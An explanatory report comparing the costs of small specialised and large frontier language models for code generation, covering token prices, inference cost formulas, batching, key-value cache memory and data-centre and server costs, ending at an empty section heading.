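# Small specialised language models versus large frontier models for code generation: what each costs and when each pays

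## The two kinds of model and the coding work they compete for

A language model is a computer program that continues a text. It computes how likely each possible next fragment is, adds one, and repeats with the longer text until the reply is complete. Code is also text, so a model trained on enough of it can write software. Programmers use these models to finish lines as they type, explain unfamiliar code, find bugs and, increasingly, complete whole tasks.

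A company that wants help with coding can rent a very large general model from the laboratory that built it and pay by the amount of text processed. Or it can run a much smaller model, often one tuned for programming, on a single server or even a laptop. The small model needs far less computation for each fragment of text, but the large model gets more of the hard work right, and failed work also costs money. Whether the small model's savings on computation outweigh the cost of its additional failures depends on the kind of work and how much of it the company has.

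### Tokens, parameters and context

Practitioners call the fragments tokens. A token is often part of a word, and sellers charge by the token. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, charges one rate for input tokens, which the customer sends; a lower rate for cached input tokens, which its machines have already processed; and another rate for output tokens, which the model writes.

A model's parameters, or weights, are the numbers it learned in training, and a machine that runs the model must hold all of them in memory. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese laboratory Z.ai released in June 2026, has 753 billion parameters and takes up 1.51 terabytes, or about two bytes per parameter (Willison (2026), in *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM*). Like many large models, it is a "mixture of experts", a design that uses only some of the parameters for each token. In GLM-5.2, 40 billion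 parameters are active for each token. The design saves computation but not memory, because the next token may need different parameters.

Inference means running a trained model to produce output. In each call, the model works from its context, which is all the text in that call, including instructions, source files and earlier steps of the task. The model keeps nothing between calls, so the software around it has to resend the history each time. While the model writes, the machine stores intermediate results for the context in a key-value cache, so it doesn't have to reprocess the whole context for each new token. This cache takes up additional memory. According to *The Best Local Coding Models for Any Setup* (2026), a guide from the coding-tool maker Kilo, the model Qwen 3.5 9B runs on a graphics card with 8 gigabytes of memory if the context stays under about 32,000 tokens. The guide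 recommends a 12-gigabyte card for 128,000 tokens and a 16-gigabyte card for 262,000.

A seller can also keep a customer's processed context between calls, which is why cached input is cheap. According to Anthropic's *Pricing*, a cached token on Claude Fable 5.2, the company's most capable generally available model, costs one fortieth as much as a new one.

### What buyers pay for

Line completion takes one model call. The editor sends the code around the cursor, and the model returns the few tokens that probably come next. In a chat, the programmer asks a question, reads the answer and decides what to do with it. A coding agent works in a loop, with software called a harness around the model. The model outputs a request for a file, and the harness fetches it. The model then outputs an edit, and the harness applies it, runs the tests and adds the results to the context of the next call. The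 loop runs until the model signals that the task is done. The choice of harness affects the bill. In *Local Open-Weight LLMs in Coding Harnesses*, Raschka tried several and noticed that Anthropic's Claude Code seemed to use twice as many tokens as OpenAI's Codex.

The work itself falls into roughly five kinds, which differ in how long a programmer will wait and in how much a mistake costs.

Code completion while typing needs speed above all. Kilo lists it among the tasks that suit models under 15 billion parameters, along with explaining code, writing commit messages (the short notes that describe a change) and generating single functions. These are all short tasks, even though Kilo's product runs such models and the company has no reason to understate what they can do.

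Small edits come next, either a fix to one function or the same change across many files. Anthropic recommends its cheapest model for these edits in *Claude Haiku 5.5*. Programmers also use models on their own machines for some of this work. Georgi Gerganov, who created the llama.cpp software for running models locally, wrote that he used the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.6-27B almost daily for "small mundane tasks" and found it "nothing really impressive, but definitely a helpful tool" (comment reposted by Willison, 2026).

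In code review, the model looks for faults in a change someone else has written, which involves a lot of reading and little writing. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 5.5* lists review alongside building features, debugging and refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does) as work for the company's everyday frontier model.

Delegated subtasks arise when a stronger model plans a larger job and hands well-defined pieces of it to a cheaper one. Long agent tasks may have loose instructions and involve several codebases. Anthropic reports in *Claude Fable 5.2* that the model can run ambiguous engineering work for days and coordinate hundreds of subordinate agents.

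### Small, specialised, open and frontier

People often mean different things by "small model". *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (Belcak and colleagues, 2025), a paper by researchers at the chip maker Nvidia, usefully defines a model as small if it fits onto a common consumer device and responds fast enough there to serve one user's agent. In 2025 that meant most models below 10 billion parameters.

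The definition of a small model changes with the hardware, and by 2026 it can include models of about 30 billion parameters. Raschka got roughly 40 tokens a second from 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts models on a Mac and judged that speed usable for everyday work. Willison (2026), in *Qwen 3.8 27B is excellent, but it defaults to wildly overthinking things*, considers 27 billion parameters an excellent size for a "reasonably specced laptop". However, one of his own test machines had 128 gigabytes of memory, which few office laptops have.

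A specialised model is trained further for one kind of work, such as programming or a single company's codebase. Its makers may do this by fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrower set of examples. If a stronger model generated the examples, the method is called distillation. An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download and run. A frontier model is one of the most capable general models of its time, and customers normally rent it from its developer.

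Small, specialised and open are independent of one another:

| Model and maker | Parameters | Small? | Specialised in code? | Open weights? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Devstral Small 2, Mistral | 24 billion | If stretched to 30 billion | Yes | Yes |
| Qwen 3.8 27B, Alibaba | 27 billion | If stretched to 30 billion | No | Yes |
| GLM-5.2, Z.ai | 753 billion (40 billion active) | No | In part | Yes |
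| Composer 2.5, Cursor | 1.04 trillion (32 billion active) | No | Yes | No |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, Anthropic | Not published | Unknown | No | No |

Devstral Small 2 is small, specialised and open. *Devstral Small 2 Review 2026* (Chan, 2026) reviews the case for using it as a coding agent on a single consumer graphics card. Composer 2.5 is just as specialised, since Cursor trained it for the agent in its own code editor, but it has about a trillion parameters. Cursor built it on an open-weight model, Kimi K2.5, and sells access to the result, as *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* explains. GLM-5.2 is open but too large for any laptop. A 9-billion-parameter model that a firm tunes on its own code and keeps to itself is small and specialised but not open.

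Low price is a fourth property, and the one people most often confuse with small size. Anthropic markets Haiku 5.5 as a "small model", but it publishes no parameter count, and nobody outside the company can check the model's size by running it on a laptop. Haiku is not a specialist either. Anthropic writes in *Claude models explained* that none of its model classes specialises in one type of work, and that they differ in price, speed and how hard a problem they can reliably handle.

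Much of the evidence cited in favour of small models concerns models that are merely cheap or open. If GLM-5.2 does well on a coding test, that matters to a firm that can afford the servers and wants to avoid depending on one laboratory, but it is not evidence about a 9-billion-parameter model running on a developer's own computer. Likewise, Haiku's low price shows what a laboratory can charge for tokens at enormous volume, which may have little to do with what a firm would pay to produce its own.

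### The case for each side

Belcak and colleagues argue for small models on the grounds that most calls inside an agent are narrow and repetitive and require a fixed output format, so a generalist's breadth goes unused. By their figures, serving a 7-billion-parameter model requires 10 to 30 times less time, energy and computation than serving one of 70 to 175 billion. Fine-tuning takes a few hours of GPU time, so a firm can fix a fault overnight. The agent's logs can supply the training examples, and as a rule of thumb 10,000 to 100,000 are enough. The model can also run offline, so code can stay on the firm's machines. When a step needs general reasoning, the agent can send only that step to a large model.

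The argument for frontier models is that customers should compare the cost of a completed task rather than the price of a token. Anthropic advises customers to start with the most intelligent model available, because it takes fewer turns and less thinking to get the work right, so the cost per task "is often lower for more intelligent models" even when each token costs more. A team that starts with a weaker model also finds it harder to tell whether a failure comes from the model or from its own set-up. Frontier laboratories also benefit from scale. They keep their machines busy by pooling requests from many customers, whereas a firm's private model may stand idle all night, and the firm has to pay engineers to look after it.

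Both sides have a commercial interest, and neither argument is decisive. Anthropic supports its advice with curves that it labels as illustrative, not plotted from benchmark data. Belcak and colleagues compare computation, not prices, and concede that "the jury is still out" on the advantages of pooling. The deeper disagreement is about whether the work can be divided into simple tasks. Belcak and colleagues expect agents to break a complex problem into pieces so simple that a large model's wider understanding adds little. If programming does break up that way, the small model's lower running cost should make the finished job cheaper. Otherwise, the savings go on repeated attempts and programmers' time.

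### Leading models and their prices

In early December 2026, the leading frontier models for code come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. In Anthropic's published comparison, Fable 5.2 scored 69.9% on FrontierSWE v2, a test of agentic coding, against 65.5% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 61.2% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. OpenAI has since replaced GPT-6 Astra with GPT-6.2 Astra. Qwen 3.8 27B and Devstral Small 2 are prominent among the larger models that fit on a consumer device, and Qwen 3.5 9B is a strong choice among those under 10 billion parameters.

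The small open models have no ordinary list price. Anyone may download them, and the user pays for the machine. The prices below for the rented models are in dollars per million tokens. Except for GLM-5.2, they come from Anthropic, OpenAI's *Flagship models*, an earlier OpenAI price table (for GPT-6 Luna), Google Cloud's *Cost of building and deploying AI models in Agent Platform*, and Cursor's *Models & Pricing*. The article *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* reported the GLM-5.2 price when that model was released.

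| Model | New input | Cached input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 8.00 | 0.20 | 40.00 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 8.00 | 0.40 | 40.00 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.00 | 0.20 | 20.00 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon and Argon | 4.00 | 0.20 | 20.00 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 3.00 | 0.15 | 15.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 2.00 | 0.10 | 10.00 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.00 | 0.10 | 10.00 |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 1.50 | 0.075 | 7.50 |
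| GLM-5.2 | 1.40 | 0.26 | 4.40 |
| Composer 2.5 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 2.50 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 (prompts up to 100,000 tokens) | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.50 |
| GPT-6 Luna (short prompts) | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.50 |

Fable 5.2 costs 80 times as much as Haiku 5.5 for new input and for output, but only 20 times as much for cached input. GLM-5.2 charges about a sixth of Fable's rate for new input but more than Fable for cached input, while Composer 2.5 charges the same as Fable for cached input. Comparing only the prices of new input and output can be badly misleading, because agents resend their context at every step and so most of the tokens they use are cached input.

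### A firm of 200 developers

A worked example helps to keep the sums concrete. Suppose a firm has 200 developers, and each starts 10 agent tasks a day on 20 working days a month. That makes 40,000 tasks. Suppose also that a task consists of 20 model calls of 50,000 tokens each, one million tokens in all. On an average call 47,500 tokens are context that the seller has already processed, 2,000 are new and 500 are the model's output. At $5 per million new input tokens, $0.50 for cached input and $25 for output, the bill for one task is:

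| | Tokens | Price per million | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cached input | 950,000 | $0.50 | $0.475 |
| New input | 40,000 | $5.00 | $0.200 |
| Output | 10,000 | $25.00 | $0.250 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | | $0.925 |

The month comes to $37,000, or $185 per developer. Just over half of it pays for text that the seller's machines have processed before.

All of these quantities are assumptions. The example keeps the context the same size throughout a task, but in practice it grows. The example also leaves out the surcharge for storing text in the cache. Anthropic charges 1.25 times the input price to store text for five minutes, which would add five cents to each task if the agent stored all its new input. The $0.925 is the price of one attempt, whether or not the code works.

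The three rates are those of Claude Opus 5 and its predecessor Opus 4.8, both of which Cursor still lists. The same tokens would cost $0.55 a task and $22,000 a month on the newer Opus 5.5. On Fable 5.2, Anthropic's best generally available model, they would cost $0.91 and $36,400, which is close to the example's bill. The example's $185 per developer is also plausible for a real company. According to a web post, *What Does Claude Fable 5 Actually Cost in Production?*, Uber spent an average of $150 to $250 per engineer a month on coding models in early 2026, with heavy users at $500 to $2,000, though these figures are second-hand.

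## What it costs to produce a token on small and large models

The cost of producing a token, as distinct from its list price, depends on the size of the model, the speed of the machine's memory and the number of people sharing the machine. A firm can use these to estimate the cost roughly for its own machines, and more roughly for an AI laboratory's.

### Reading the prompt and writing the reply

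A model handles each call in two phases. During prefill it processes whatever part of the prompt is not already in the cache. These tokens are all available at once, so the chip can process thousands in parallel, and its speed is limited by how fast it can do arithmetic. During decode the model generates its reply one token at a time, because each token depends on the ones before it. At each step the chip has to fetch the weights from memory again, which usually takes longer than the arithmetic.

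Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, a paper from the research group Epoch AI, derives the cost of both phases from hardware specifications. Each parameter in use takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, so:

operations per token ≈ 2 × active parameters

A "dense" model uses all its parameters for every token, with about two operations per parameter, so a model with 32 billion parameters needs about 64 billion operations per token. This estimate leaves out attention, the step that relates each token to all the earlier ones, which takes more work as the context grows. In a 32-billion-parameter model with 64 layers and 40 attention heads of size 128, attention adds about 66 billion operations per token at a context of 50,000 tokens, roughly doubling the total.

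For a single user, memory sets the writing speed:

tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes of weights read per token

At 16 bits (two bytes) per parameter, the 32-billion model has 64 GB of weights. The H100, a widely used data-centre GPU from Nvidia, can fetch 3.3 terabytes a second, so it can write at most 52 tokens a second for one user. The cost follows from that:

cost per token = machine cost per hour ÷ tokens produced per hour

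Erdil assumes an H100 rents for $2 an hour. At 52 tokens a second, that comes to $10.80 per million tokens, which is more than Anthropic charges for output from Sonnet 5.5. At that speed, the chip uses about 0.3% of its arithmetic capacity.

The speed formula gives an upper limit, and large installations run well below it. *InferenceX Articles*, from the chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that a server with eight of Nvidia's newer B200 chips has enough bandwidth to write 3,047 tokens a second for one user of GLM-5, but the fastest result from conventional software was 256 tokens a second. Most of the lost time goes to starting and synchronising many small pieces of work. A small model on a single chip at least avoids the delays between chips.

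### Sharing the weights among users

The remedy for idle arithmetic is batching. The chip fetches the weights once and uses them to write the next token for many users. For the same 32-billion model on one H100, leaving out the memory that each user's context needs, the formulas give:

| Users at once | Tokens per second, each | Tokens per second, total | Cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
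| 1 | 52 | 52 | $10.80 |
| 10 | 52 | 520 | $1.08 |
| 100 | 52 | 5,200 | $0.11 |
| 300 | 52 | 15,500 | $0.036 |
| 600 | 26 | 15,600 | $0.036 |

Up to about 300 users, each additional user adds almost no cost. Beyond that, arithmetic becomes the limit, and a larger batch slows everyone down without increasing total output. The threshold is the batch size at which fetching the weights takes as long as doing the arithmetic. For a dense model, it depends on the chip and the number of bytes per parameter, not on the model's size.

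Batching lowers costs less than this in real systems, but the reduction is still large. In SemiAnalysis' *Qwen 3.5 397B-A17B · Performance per Dollar*, a model with 397 billion parameters (17 billion active) cost $0.038 per million tokens on a B300 chip with about 11 sessions running and $0.014 with about 40. On the older H200, SemiAnalysis measured $0.121 with about 4 sessions and $0.027 with about 22.

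Large batches make each user wait longer for tokens. In one configuration in the SemiAnalysis articles, raising each user's speed from 25 to 260 tokens a second cut the chip's total output from 5,900 tokens a second to 200, which made each token about 30 times more expensive. A cost per token is therefore of little use without the speed at which the user received it.

### Equal arithmetic, unequal memory

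In a mixture of experts such as Composer 2.5, the arithmetic is modest for the model's size. In round figures, such a model compares with a dense 32-billion one as follows:

| | 32 billion, dense | 1 trillion, 32 billion active |
|---|---|---|
| Operations per token, without attention | 64 billion | 64 billion |
| Weights at 16 bits | 64 GB | 2,000 GB |
| Weights at 4 bits | 16 GB | 500 GB |
| Smallest H100 installation at 16 bits | One chip | Four servers of eight chips |
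| Smallest H100 installation at 4 bits | One chip | One server of eight chips |

Batching also affects the two models differently. With one user, the large model fetches only the experts that the next token needs, about a thirty-second of the total. With several users, different tokens need different experts, so the model has to fetch more of them. Erdil's formula for the share of experts that a batch needs is 1 − (1 − 1/s)^b, where s is the ratio of all experts to active ones and b is the number of users. If s is 32 and nearly all the parameters belong to experts, a batch of 10 users needs 27% of them and a batch of 42 needs 74%. With 42 users, the trillion-parameter model fetches about 1,470 GB at each step, compared with 64 GB for the dense model.

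The large model therefore needs far more simultaneous users before its tokens become cheap. By the same reasoning, it spends as much time on arithmetic as on moving data to and from memory only at about 9,500 simultaneous users, compared with 300 for the dense model. A laboratory has that many users at once, but a firm with 200 developers does not.

Erdil's full model, which includes delays between chips, roughly indicates the penalty at moderate scale. For providers whose customers pay extra for speed, it estimates a cost per million tokens of $0.27 for the dense Llama 3 70B on 7 H100s and $1.10 for DeepSeek-V3 on 54 H100s. DeepSeek-V3 uses about 37 billion parameters per token, roughly half as many as Llama, but it has 671 billion to store and fetch.

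Better connections between chips recover some of this. SemiAnalysis measured a peak of 4,021 tokens a second per chip for Kimi K2.5, the model underlying Composer, on ordinary B200 servers, and 12,587 in a GB200 rack, which links 72 chips closely. A chip in the rack costs only about 8% more per hour to own, so each token costs roughly a third as much if the operator has enough work to fill the rack.

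### Why a model that fits on one GPU may need eight

All users share the weights, but each has a separate context, and the machine keeps a key-value cache for every one. For each token in the context, the cache holds a key and a value (two lists of numbers) in every layer and for every key-value head, one of the parallel parts of the attention step:

cache per token = 2 × layers × key-value heads × head size × bytes per number

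A 32-billion-parameter model with 64 layers and 8 key-value heads of size 128 needs 262,144 bytes (about 0.26 MB) of key-value cache per token at 16-bit precision. A context of 50,000 tokens therefore takes up about 13 GB.

The firm of 200 developers starts 2,000 agent tasks a day. If each task lasts 10 minutes and the tasks are spread evenly over eight hours, about 42 run at once. Their contexts need about 550 GB of memory and the model's weights need another 64 GB. The total, about 614 GB, nearly fills eight 80 GB H100s. A single H100 can hold the weights, but that leaves only 16 GB, enough for the context of one task.

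Advice about which model fits on which card is usually written for a single user. For example, Crupi, Tufano and Bavota (2026), in *Improving Code Generation via Small Language Model-as-a-judge*, match a 4-billion-parameter model to a 12 GB consumer card and a 27-billion-parameter model to an 80 GB data-centre card. They do note that more developers need more hardware, and with long agent contexts this extra hardware can become the main cost.

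The example's assumptions are reasonable. *TraceLab*, by Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, covers about 4,300 sessions by 43 developers using Claude Code and Codex in 2025 and 2026. Requests took 4.3 minutes on average, and at that length only 18 of the firm's tasks would run at once. But the contexts averaged about 154,000 tokens, three times the example's figure, so 18 tasks would raise the cache to about 720 GB. The cache would be larger at peak times, since these figures are averages.

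The cache takes time to read as well as space to store, and batching doesn't reduce the reading time per token, because the machine must read a user's whole 13 GB cache to write each of that user's tokens. On an H100 at $2 an hour, this alone costs $2.21 per million output tokens, however many users there are. Reading the weights, shared among 42 users, adds $0.26. Both figures assume perfect use of the memory's bandwidth, and both are far above the $0.036 in the batching table, so long contexts remove much of the saving that people expect from a small model.

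Engineers have several ways to shrink the cache:

- **Fewer bits.** Storing the cache at 8 bits halves it to 275 GB. With the weights at 4 bits, the whole set-up needs 291 GB and fits on four H100s instead of eight. Erdil notes that compressing the cache can make the model's output worse. Reducing only the weights of Llama 3 70B from 16 bits to 4 cuts the estimated cost from $0.70 to $0.23 per million tokens and the installation from 13 chips to 4.
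- **A different attention design.** The example's model already lets 40 attention heads share 8 sets of keys and values. DeepSeek-V3 goes further and stores a compressed version, about 60 KB per token, so the firm's 42 contexts would need only 126 GB. A model 20 times as large can thus have a cache less than a quarter the size. Kimi K3 replaces the growing cache in most of its layers with a summary of fixed size, although serving software still has to save copies of that summary at intervals so that it can resume an earlier context.
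- **Cheaper storage.** While an agent waits for a test run or a developer's reply, the machine can move its cache to ordinary server memory. Keeping 13 GB on an H100 for five minutes ties up nearly 3 cents' worth of the chip, whereas processing the 50,000 tokens again costs about half a cent.
- **Shorter contexts.** AI-Radar's *Qwen 3.5 27B* reports a tenfold rise in a server's output after engineers made four changes, among them cutting the maximum context from 131,000 tokens to 4,000. A coding agent could hardly work within that limit, though line completion could.

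Large models have the same problem. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, which has about 1.6 trillion parameters, on B200 and B300 chips. The B300 has 50% more memory than the B200, but its cache held nearly twice as many tokens (43 million against 22 million). The weights take up the same space on both chips, so all the extra memory goes to users' contexts.

### How much cheaper a 7-billion-parameter model should be

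Belcak and colleagues claim a 10- to 30-fold saving for a 7-billion-parameter model. That is about right for the arithmetic of dense models, since the larger models they compare it with are 10 to 25 times its size. But today's leading open models are sparse, meaning they use only some of their parameters for each token. DeepSeek V4 Pro uses 49 billion and GLM-5.2 uses 40 billion, so the saving in arithmetic from using a dense 7-billion-parameter model instead is only six- or sevenfold.

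The speed gain is also smaller when a provider can split a model across many chips. Erdil finds that the shortest achievable delay per token grows roughly with the square root of a dense model's size, which would make the 7-billion model three to five times faster. Google's PaLM models fit this pattern, since the 540-billion-parameter version was 68 times as large as the smallest and took 8 times as long per token. The price gap was also moderate in 2024, when the hosting company Fireworks charged $0.20 per million tokens for Llama 3 8B and $0.90 for the 70B version, although the smaller model also ran more than twice as fast.

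The small model's advantage is clearest when traffic is low. With 42 users and short contexts, the dense 32-billion-parameter model fetches 1.5 GB of weights per token, and the trillion-parameter model fetches 35 GB. Belcak and colleagues add that a small model needs little or no splitting across chips, which makes the installation easier to maintain. For a firm that has to keep its code on its own premises, the small model may be the only one that makes economic sense.

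The same facts explain why the laboratories benefit from pooling requests. The example firm works 160 hours a month out of about 730, so a server it rents around the clock is idle 78% of the time, and each token costs at least 4.6 times as much as on a machine that is always busy. A specialised model is even harder to keep busy because it can't do other kinds of work. If maintaining the servers took $10,000 of an engineer's time each month, that would add $0.25 per million to the cost of the firm's 40 billion tokens.

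Belcak and colleagues accept this objection but reply that new scheduling software such as Nvidia's Dynamo makes computing clusters more flexible, and that set-up costs are falling. Both may be true, but these changes help large operators at least as much. Several of the best results for trillion-parameter models in SemiAnalysis's tests used Dynamo.

### Measured costs

SemiAnalysis has run a public benchmark of serving costs since October 2025, when Chen, Patel and Nishball (2025) introduced the first edition in *InferenceMAX™*. Like the formula above, it divides a chip's hourly cost by the tokens the chip produces in an hour. SemiAnalysis' *MiniMax M2.5/M2.7 · Performance per Dollar* puts the cost of owning a B200 at $1.73 an hour for the largest cloud companies. In SemiAnalysis' *Running Qwen3.5 on B200*, the chip produced a total of 12,503 tokens a second with Qwen3.5 397B while each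 user received 50 tokens a second. At that rate, the chip produces 45 million tokens an hour at a cost of $0.038 per million, which matches the published figure.

The early tests used short, separate prompts, typically 8,000 tokens in and 1,000 out. The newer AgentX test replays the pattern of 393 real Claude Code sessions, including their growing contexts, pauses for tools and parallel subagents. According to SemiAnalysis' *Agentic Benchmark for LLM Inference*, the median request has 142,016 input tokens and 444 output tokens. The test replaces the text with synthetic tokens, so it measures the cost of serving a model, not whether the code works.

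SemiAnalysis' *Agentic Inference Costs* gives these costs for 2026, in dollars per million tokens at 50 tokens a second per user. The B300 and GB300 are Nvidia chips, and the MI355X is an AMD chip.

| Model | Total parameters | B300 | GB300 | MI355X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 397 billion | 0.014 | No result | 0.006 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 552 billion | 0.004 | 0.006 | 0.006 |
| GLM-5.2 and 5.3 | 744 billion | No result | No result | 0.024 |
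| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.6 trillion | 0.011 | 0.011 | 0.018 |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 0.103 | 0.038 | 0.063 |

These costs are this low only because nearly all the tokens are cached input, which takes little processing. They also apply to very large owners running well-tuned machines under heavy load. Still, they show that cost depends only loosely on model size. On the MI355X, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters is cheaper to serve than one with 744 billion.

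Software accounts for some of the irregularity, and it changes quickly. SemiAnalysis' *Agentic inference costs*, a later set of results at 100 tokens a second, puts DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at $0.001 on the GB300, 56% less than on 2 October. Qwen3.8 Flash Next cost more on the same chip, at $0.004, although it is the smaller model, with 176 billion parameters, of which it uses 6 billion per token.

Dense models that fit on one chip aren't clearly cheaper per token either. In October 2025, Techedt (2025) reported more than 10,000 tokens a second per B200 for the dense Llama 3.3 70B, at 50 tokens a second per user. At the ownership cost above, that is a little under $0.05 per million tokens. The 27-billion-parameter model in AI-Radar's report reached about 11,500 tokens a second per B200, or $0.042 per million, with its context limited to 4,000 tokens. Qwen3.5, which has 397 billion parameters but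 only 17 billion active, costs $0.038 per million on the same chip with longer prompts. The tests differ in workload and date, so these figures can't reliably rank the three models. They suggest, though, that a small dense model has no large cost advantage over a well-designed sparse one when both are busy.

A small model costs much more per token when its machine handles few requests. *DrugTargetWorld* (2026), which tests AI agents on a synthetic biobank, lists the cost of running several models for 60 episodes each. The researchers hosted Qwen3 8B themselves and valued the machine time at $2.50 per GPU-hour. The run cost $13.22 for 13 million tokens, or about $1.02 per million. The larger GLM-4 32B cost $0.71 per million on the same basis, partly because it wrote less. Qwen3 8B produced only about 112 output tokens a second, which suggests that it was processing few requests at once.

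Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 did the same 60 episodes for $15.35, so hosting the small model saved about $2 before any staff costs. At the lower rates of the newer Haiku 5.5, the same number of tokens would cost about $1.50. The researchers were not trying to minimise serving costs, and a better set-up would have been much cheaper to run. But a firm's first server may well be more like theirs than like those in SemiAnalysis tests.

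Faster replies raise the cost per token for every model. In SemiAnalysis' *Inference Cost per Million Tokens*, Qwen3.5 on the B300 with short prompts costs $0.119 per million tokens at 200 tokens a second per user, compared with $0.036 at 50 tokens a second. DeepSeek V4 Pro costs between $1.41 and $5.92 at the higher speed, and no chip ran it that fast in the coding-agent test. Line completion needs quick replies, so small models have a larger cost advantage there than these averages imply.

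### The seller's cost and the buyer's price

The example firm's agent task uses a million tokens, so its price can stand next to the measured cost of a million tokens:

| Model | Price of the task | Measured machine cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | $0.35 | $0.024 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | At least $0.09 | $0.011 to $0.018 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $0.91 | $0.038 to $0.114, with Kimi K3 as a stand-in |

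The DeepSeek price is based on the peak rates that *Can AI Scientists Coordinate at Runtime?* (2026) recorded in September 2026, which were $1.32 for new input and $3.96 for output. It counts cached input as free, so the true price is higher. The figure for Fable is a guess because Anthropic doesn't publish the model's size. Quilici and colleagues place it in the same range as Kimi K3 and use Kimi K3 as a proxy.

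Margin explains only some of the large gaps between price and serving cost. Serving the example's tasks would cost more than the table shows, because they contain about three times as much output as the benchmark's typical request, and output is the expensive part. Sellers also have to pay for idle capacity, staff, research and training the next model.

Competition can bring the price much closer to the cost. Erdil estimated that in 2024, companies hosting Llama 3 charged less than twice what they would have paid to rent the chips. Anyone could host Llama 3, so no company could charge much of a premium for exclusive access, whereas Anthropic alone sets the price of Fable.

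Token prices only roughly follow the machine's costs. Prefill keeps the chip's arithmetic units busy, while decode leaves them mostly idle, so Erdil calculates that a new input token should cost about a third as much as an output token when contexts are short. In May 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini cost $0.75 per million new input tokens and six times as much, $4.50, per million output tokens, according to *Better, Faster, Stronger* (2026). Long contexts justify some of that wider gap, because the machine rereads the whole cache for every token it writes. Cached input cost $0.075 per million tokens. It needs almost no arithmetic, and the customer pays mainly for the memory it occupies. Cached input made up 59.5% of the bill at list prices in the sessions that Zhu and colleagues collected.

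When a firm compares the cost of running its own small model with the price of a frontier model, some of the saving it finds comes from using a smaller model and some from no longer paying the laboratory's margin. The firm could also avoid much of that margin by renting a large open model from one of several competing hosts, without having to keep its own servers busy or employ staff to maintain them.

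## Data centres, own servers and laptops: machines, power, storage and the break-even with a paid service

Someone has to buy or rent a machine before it can produce cheap tokens, and the bills continue however little work it does. The machine may be a laboratory's data centre, a firm's own server or a graphics card in a developer's workstation. These differ enormously in price, but a firm can cost them all in the same way and then work out how many tasks a month the machine must handle to cost less than a paid service.

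### A frontier data centre

The industry measures data centres by electrical power, and a one-gigawatt site draws about as much as a million American homes. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) puts the typical capital cost at $44 billion per gigawatt of server power. Computing hardware accounts for $30 billion, and the building, land, construction work, and electrical and cooling equipment account for the other $14 billion. The electronics manufacturer Foxconn expects a gigawatt of Vera Rubin, the successor to Nvidia's Blackwell chips, to cost up to $47 billion, according to Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Data Centers Could Cost $47 Billion Per Gigawatt*. About $32 billion of that would pay for 3,557 racks at $9.1 million each.

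The research firm Bernstein gives a similar split in *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost*. Mechanical and electrical systems account for close to a third of the total. Generators and turbines make up about 6%, transformers about 5% and backup power supplies about 4%.

Epoch AI also estimates, using a model, that a one-gigawatt site costs its owner $8.5 billion a year. Each dollar spent on servers adds 24 cents to the yearly cost, including the cost of capital, while each dollar spent on buildings adds 13 cents because buildings last longer. Power costs about $0.6 billion a year, or 7% of the total, assuming electricity at 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour, 71% utilisation and a 14% allowance for cooling and other overheads. Foxconn's figure of $1.3 billion for electricity would fit a price of about 15 cents at constant full load. The lifespan of the servers affects the total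 much more than the electricity price or utilisation does. The yearly cost rises to about $13 billion if the servers last three years and falls to about $7 billion if they last seven.

If a rack of 72 chips draws about 130 kilowatts, Epoch AI's total is about $1.75 per chip-hour, close to the $1.73 that SemiAnalysis uses for a B200. Epoch AI's total includes wages, which the operator can spread over half a million chips.

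### A server with eight GPUs

A firm with one server pays more for the same hour. Third-party estimates collected by IntuitionLabs put a server with eight H200 chips at $320,000 to $420,000 and one with eight B200s at $400,000 to $500,000. Rental prices vary much more. Laurent (2026), in *Cloud GPU Rental Prices*, lists an eight-chip H100 server at $55.04 an hour from Amazon and $88.49 from Google, while specialist companies offer H100s from $1.99 per chip-hour. Over a full month of 730 hours, the choices compare as follows:

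| Eight GPUs for a month | Cost |
|---|---|
| H200 server bought for $370,000, with electricity | $8,500 |
| H100s from a specialist at $2 per chip-hour | $11,700 |
| H100s from Amazon, on demand | $40,200 |
| H100s from Google, on demand | $64,600 |

The first row applies Epoch AI's 24 cents a year to the purchase price and assumes the server draws 10 kilowatts and electricity costs 15 cents per kilowatt-hour. It leaves out the room, cooling and staff. If an engineer's time on the server costs $10,000 a month, as in the earlier example, the engineer costs more than the server.

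Owning hardware looks attractive because old chips are keeping their value. In Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference*, a five-year rental of an A100, a chip announced in 2020, costs 80% as much per hour as a one-month rental, compared with 60% for the H100 and 54% for the B200. Renters wouldn't pay so much for the later years if they expected these chips to be worthless in three years. However, the long-term prices are analysts' estimates, and Ornn sells GPU price data.

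Renting a server is cheaper to get out of than buying one, but a machine has to be available. *The Great GPU Shortage* (SemiAnalysis) reports that almost none were in early 2026. *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (Phillips, 2026) reports that GPU rents then rose during the year while token prices fell. Both changes favour paying by the token for a firm choosing between that and renting a server in December 2026. A firm that bought its server earlier at least avoids the higher rents.

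### A card for each developer

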